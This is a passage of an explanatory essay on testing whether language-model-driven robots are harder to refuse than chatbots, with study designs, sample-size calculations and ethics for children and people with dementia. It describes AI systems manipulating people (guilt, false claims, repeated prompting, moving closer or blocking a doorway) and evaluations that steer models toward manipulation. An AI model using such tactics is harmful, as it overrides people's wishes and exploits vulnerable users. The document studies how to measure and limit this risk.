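That standard is ISO 13482. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), the 2014 edition covers dangers such as battery charging and robot motion, but no ethical hazards. The next edition may also omit them. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of that edition, has headings for collisions, noise, data privacy and "mental stress", but none for persuasion or manipulation. Like the 2014 edition, the draft excludes robot toys, so it would not apply to a talking teddy bear such as Kumma. In June 2026, ISO had a final draft awaiting approval.

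The British standard BS 8611 comes closer. Its publisher, BSI (2023), describes the current edition as a guide to ethical hazards, including psychological and social ones. *RoboTed* (2020), which applied the previous edition to a robot toy, lists deception, addiction and loss of trust among the hazards. The standard defines ethical risk as the probability of harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to a hazard. Estimating that probability for a persuasive robot requires measuring how people respond to it. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* describes a table in the previous edition that pairs hazards with ways to reduce them and ways to check the result. But BS 8611 is guidance, so manufacturers don't have to run those checks.

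Designers can decide what to test by working through a robot's functions one at a time. In *EHAZOP* (2024), participants applied guidewords such as "more" and "opposite" to the functions of Ari, an assistive robot. When they asked what would happen if Ari's social behaviour went beyond what the user expected, they identified robot addiction, in which someone comes to prefer Ari's company to other people's. They also found three hazards they thought they would have missed without the method. The method produces a list of plausible harms but doesn't show how likely they are.

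The engineering association IEEE approved a project on nudging by robots in June 2017, and the resulting standard was still a draft in August 2026. IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* would require organisations to follow set processes for design, monitoring and evaluation, and to produce documents as evidence. ISO's draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging*, covers nudging by AI in general. IEEE (2026) has also finished a standard on AI partners that imitate empathy. None of the published summaries mentions comparing a robot with the same system on a screen.

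Some AI developers test their models for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from AI. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The framework's April 2026 version still lists harmful manipulation under misuse. One commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

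In Google DeepMind's tests (2026), researchers measure people's attitudes and then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group gets information without AI, one talks to a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, and one talks to a model without that steering. Afterwards the researchers measure attitudes again, give people a chance to act, and debrief them. They record efficacy (whether the model changes people's minds or behaviour) and propensity (how often it tries manipulative tactics).

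In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks that its framework tracks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers of the most advanced models should assess. The code defines this as influence on large populations or on people who make high-stakes decisions, which might include selling a subscription to a million lonely people but would probably not include selling it to one.

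Robot safety research mostly concerns physical danger. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, for example, tests whether a robot's model recognises situations that could injure someone. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with less work on social and ethical aspects. A humanoid could therefore do well on the usual safety tests without anyone having checked how easily its owner can say no to it.

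### One model in five forms

To find out what a body adds, researchers could randomly assign each person to receive the same request in one of five forms: by text, by voice, from a virtual agent, from a remote robot or from a robot in the room. The same language model would make the request in every form, with the same goal, instructions and information about the person. Comparing each form with the one before it would show what each added feature contributes.

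The test also needs a group that has the same opportunity, for example to donate money, but isn't asked. If 20% of this group donate and 45% of another group donate after a typed request, the request raised the donation rate by 25 percentage points. A further group would get the request from a human in the room, which would show how large the robot's influence is compared with a person's. The human could repeat the model's replies from an earpiece, so that the words come from the same source as the robot's.

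Small differences between the forms could spoil the comparison. All the spoken versions should have the same voice and delay before replying. The virtual agent should copy the robot's shape, size and movements, and the video of the remote robot should show it at life size. Any object involved in the request, such as a donation box, should be in the person's room in every condition. In Shinozawa and Yamato's rabbit experiment, the location of the task could reverse a robot's advantage.

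Message length is harder to settle, because a model can write far more than it can say in the same time. A thorough test would include two text groups. In one, the model's messages would be limited to the length and speed of speech, which would isolate the effect of how the message is delivered. In the other, the model would write freely, which would show how a real chatbot compares with a real robot.

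A language model's wording also varies from one conversation to the next. Vonschallen and colleagues instructed their robot's model to keep arguing for its position without compromise, and they used a fixed order of tasks because the model could not reliably follow a more complicated procedure. Newer models should follow procedures more reliably, but their wording will still vary. A reasonable compromise is to script the first request and let the model answer objections freely.

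Researchers should record every conversation, but they shouldn't adjust the main result for differences in what the model said. If people object less to a robot in the room, the model will give fewer counterarguments, which is one way the body affects the outcome. The recordings would help explain the result afterwards and show how often the model used guilt, false claims or pressure. For robots, the people rating the recordings would also have to look for physical tactics, such as moving closer or standing in a doorway.

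### What to ask people to do

Requests should range from harmless to costly, and at least one task should involve an opinion and not a favour.

| Request | What it costs the person | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Move a book to another shelf | Almost nothing | Whether people understand and cooperate |
| Do a dull task for 15 more minutes | Time | Whether people find it hard to stop |
| Donate half of a £10 bonus | Money | Whether people give up something they own |
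| Share the contacts on their phone | Privacy, including other people's | Whether people take a risk they might regret |
| Reconsider a view on a local policy | Nothing | Whether beliefs change, as well as behaviour |

The researchers would stop before copying any contacts and would return any donation on request. They should test the requests by text beforehand and choose versions that roughly 30% to 70% of people accept. If 95% agree to a typed request, a robot can add at most five percentage points.

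The timing of the request matters because people who think they are still taking part in an experiment may obey to help the researchers. The robotic service table that asked students to fill in a questionnaire partly avoided this problem by arriving after the study had supposedly ended. Researchers could do the same in other tests, and could pay people before the robot makes its request so that nobody thinks refusing will cost them their fee.

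Each person should get only one main request, because people who have just agreed to something small are more likely to agree to something bigger. This makes the test more expensive. If money is short, researchers could use all five forms for one moderately demanding request, and test the other requests only with the remote robot and the robot in the room.

### Measuring refusal, lasting change and regret

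The simplest outcome is the share of people who comply. To find out whether a robot is harder to refuse, researchers also need to count the prompts each person receives before firmly refusing, including any they comply with. They have to define a firm refusal in advance, which could be a clear "no" or walking out. Silence or "I'm not sure" would lead to another prompt, up to a limit of four, and the robot would stop asking after a firm refusal. Whoever judges the refusals should work from transcripts that don't reveal which form the model had.

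For a request to keep working, the share of people still going after k prompts is

share still working = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ)

where h is the share of the remaining people who firmly refuse at each prompt. Suppose 30% of them refuse at each prompt from a remote robot and 20% at each prompt from a robot in the room. After four prompts, 24% would still be working for the remote robot and 41% for the one in the room. A difference of 10 points per prompt would have grown to 17, so a test with a single request could underestimate the influence of a robot that persists. This calculation also keeps the people who never refuse, whereas the coach study with the radar images excluded those who ran out of time.

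Researchers should measure attitudes before the conversation, straight after it and about four weeks later, with no robot present at the last two measurements. If people comply more with a robot in the room but their attitudes don't change, the robot probably made refusing uncomfortable. A lasting change in attitude would suggest that the robot convinced them.

Regret is the best available sign that people acted against their own wishes. After debriefing them, researchers could offer to return the donation and count how many people accept. In an invented example, 45% of people donate after a typed request and a fifth of those take their money back, while 60% donate to a robot in the room and a third of those take it back. Regretted donations are then

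text: 45% × 1/5 = 9% of everyone asked
robot: 60% × 1/3 = 20% of everyone asked

The robot's compliance rate was 15 percentage points higher, but the share of people who donated and were willing to let the donation stand was only four points higher. That share should be calculated from everyone asked, not only those who complied, because the two forms may persuade different kinds of people. Learning about the experiment could itself cause some regret, so researchers should also ask people privately how they feel about their choice before telling them the experiment's purpose.

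Existing studies often use weaker measures than observed behavior. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of robots that encouraged healthy behavior, such as exercising, eating better or taking medicine. Twenty measured motivation by self-report, and seven of those used single questions, such as how much more motivated someone felt. Others counted exercises, coded videos or used sensors, which are better ways to find out whether people did what the robot asked.

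### How many people the test needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on how big a difference the researchers want to detect. For two compliance rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. To detect 60% compliance with one form against 45% with another,

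n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.15² ≈ 170 people per group

The test would need about 1,190 people for a single request, split among the five forms, a group that receives no request and a human comparison group. That is far more than in most experiments with robots, but only two of the groups require a robot. One robot running six sessions a day could finish the 340 sessions for those two groups in about 57 working days.

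Smaller differences are much more expensive to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people.

| Compliance in the two groups | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 70% and 45% | about 60 |
| 60% and 45% | about 170 |
| 55% and 45% | about 390 |
| 50% and 45% | about 1,560 |

These figures are for one comparison. Testing all four steps from text to a robot in the room increases the risk of at least one false positive. A simple correction is to divide the significance threshold by four, which raises the sample needed to detect a difference between 60% and 45% from 170 to about 242 people per group. Researchers mainly interested in presence could instead name the comparison between the remote robot and the robot in the room as their main one before they start.

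For outcomes such as minutes worked, the calculation uses d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 2021 coach study reported a partial eta squared of 0.07 for presence, meaning that presence explained roughly 7% of the remaining variation. That converts to a d of 2 × √(0.07/0.93), or about 0.55, so a repeat would need about 52 people per group. The study had 30 people with a coach in the room and 30 with a coach on video, which gave it only a slightly better than even chance of detecting an effect this large. If the real d is 0.3, a repeat would need about 174 people per group.

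Testing whether presence has a stronger effect for uncomfortable requests than for easy ones would require an even larger study. To detect a 15-point difference between the two effects, researchers would need four groups of about 350 people each, or 1,400 in total.

### When finding no difference counts as evidence

A manufacturer that wants to show its robot is no harder to refuse than its chatbot needs an equivalence test. The whole 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie within a margin that the researchers set in advance.

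Suppose the margin is 10 points in either direction. In the test, 45% of people comply with the robot in the room and 42.5% comply with the remote one. With 40 people in each group, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −16 to +21 points. The robot's presence might have a large effect or none, so the result is inconclusive. With 440 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval runs from about −3 to +8 points, which is good evidence that the robot's presence changes compliance with this request by less than 10 points.

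If the two forms really are equal, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of showing it is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / margin²

At 45% compliance, this gives about 424 people per group for a margin of 10 points, and about 1,700 for a margin of 5. The margin should depend on what is at stake. Among a million owners, a difference of five points means 50,000 more people agreeing to a request. That may be tolerable if the request is to drink a glass of water, but not if it is to hand over savings. Manufacturers benefit from a wide margin, so a regulator or another outside body should set it.

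*Virtual reality check* (Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme, 2023) shows how easily a small study can seem to establish that a real robot and its substitutes are equivalent. Thirty people toured an art gallery with Temi, a wheeled service robot. Ten met the real robot, ten met it in virtual reality and ten saw it on a screen. Average trust was 84 out of 100 for the real robot, 79 in virtual reality and 82 on the screen. The differences were not significant, and the researchers concluded that both substitutes were suitable for research. But the study could easily have missed a real difference, because its reported power for the comparison of trust was only 15.5%. The 95% interval for the gap between the real robot and the screen runs from about −8 to +12 points.

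### Video and virtual reality as substitutes

Video can't replace a robot in the room when the test is meant to measure the effect of physical presence. It could still save money in other parts of the test, such as choosing requests or finding out which gestures people notice, if people respond to video in much the same way as to a robot in the room.

*Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) compared how four groups of 40 people perceived a robot. One group followed a real wheeled robot around a laboratory and counted objects in pictures for it. Another did the same in a simulation by steering an avatar. The other two groups watched recordings, one of the real encounters and the other of the simulated ones.

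Some ratings were similar, including how uncomfortable the robot made people feel, but others differed. When the task was to follow the robot, people who watched the real one on video rated it more competent than those who followed it in person (5.05 against 4.65 on a seven-point scale). People who met the simulated robot rated it higher for understanding others than people who met the real one did (2.60 against 2.11 on a five-point scale). A substitute may therefore inflate some ratings and leave others unchanged, so researchers can't correct for this with a single adjustment.

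Some of the differences may come from who took part rather than from the setting, because the researchers recruited people for the real encounter through flyers and word of mouth, and everyone else through an online platform. They also measured people's opinions of the robot, not whether people obeyed it.

Virtual reality may be a better substitute than a screen when the robot's position matters. At the start of the gallery tour, people followed the real robot at an average distance of 0.74 metres and the one in virtual reality at 0.98 metres, but stayed 1.98 metres behind the one on the screen. This was partly because some people in the screen group had trouble with the gamepad, and by the last painting the three groups no longer differed significantly. Researchers who test on a screen should therefore give people plenty of practice, or they may mistake trouble with the controls for distrust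 of the robot.

Plomin and colleagues also used a looser significance threshold of 0.20 when comparing the real robot with virtual reality, because they expected no difference. By that standard, people kept further from the virtual robot at first (p = 0.057). Virtual reality seems good enough for early studies of how people respond when a robot approaches or blocks their way, particularly if a real machine could hurt someone. Before using it to study compliance, researchers should test the same request with a real robot and check that the two sets of results differ by less than a margin set in advance.

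### Testing again when the novelty has gone

People may obey a robot because it is new, or refuse because it makes them nervous. Of the 39 health studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 25 involved only one interaction. They note that researchers can't distinguish persuasion from novelty in studies this short, and that long-term studies make up a much larger share of research on health chatbots. The longest robot study they found had 119 sessions over three to six months, so longer tests are possible.

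Long studies that compare different forms are even rarer. Among the 39, one study compared a robot with a virtual agent, one with videos, one with a text display and one with a human. The comparison with a virtual agent ran for 14 daily sessions in people's homes and is a useful model for a longer test.

In such a test, everyone could use their version of the model at home for about two months. Researchers would randomly choose half of each group to get the main request in the first week and the other half in the eighth. Nobody would get it twice, so a refusal in the first week couldn't affect the answer in the eighth. If the robot's advantage is 15 points in the first week and 3 in the eighth, most of it was novelty. If the advantage grows, attachment or habit may be adding to it. Eight weeks is a guess, and researchers should check that people's daily use has levelled off by then.

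Some people will stop using the robot, and the analysis should still include them. An unused robot can't persuade anyone, so leaving these people out would exaggerate its influence in ordinary homes. Others will leave the study. If a fifth of participants do, researchers have to recruit about 213 people per group to finish with 170. Robots also break down more than phones do, so researchers should record faults, or they may think people lost interest when the robot had stopped working.

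Long tests should also include less agreeable robots. Xu and colleagues found that nearly all the robots in their review encouraged and praised people, and only two studies used negative feedback such as scolding. Results for polite robot health coaches may not apply to a robot trained to sell products.

### Children and other vulnerable people

Tests on healthy adults can't show that a robot is safe for everyone. Children, for example, went along with a group of robots that adults resisted. But testing whether a child can refuse a robot puts pressure on the child. Of the 39 health studies, nine involved older adults, four children or adolescents, and two patients.

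Informed consent is difficult even with adults, as *Knowledge Isn't Power* discusses. Telling people exactly what the robot will ask would ruin the test. Researchers can instead warn them that a machine may try to influence them, without saying when or how. After the debriefing, people should be able to reverse what they agreed to and withdraw their data.

Researchers testing children would need a parent's permission and the child's agreement. They should start with tactics that few adults regretted giving in to, and make only requests whose effects they can easily undo. For instance, a robot could ask a child for one of five stickers, which the researcher would replace afterwards. The child would practise saying no first, and an adult watching from nearby would end the session at the first sign of distress. Because the test would use only mild pressure, it could reveal that children struggle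 to refuse even a gentle request, but it couldn't show that they would resist a pushier one.

People with dementia may not remember a debriefing, or may find it upsetting, so regret is a poor measure for them. Researchers could ask relatives or carers whether a choice fits what the person normally wants, and watch for unspoken reluctance. The robot should ask for things that would benefit the person anyway, such as having a drink of water. Researchers should not test the widow's Sunday-evening sales pitch on people like her. They could test it on less vulnerable adults, using small sums that they refund afterward, and regulators could treat a strong effect there as a reason for caution.

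Ending a long test can also cause harm. Deng and colleagues warn that people can become attached to a robot and feel grief and anxiety when someone takes it away. Researchers can tell people the end date at the start, gradually reduce the robot's visits, or let people keep the robot if they want to.
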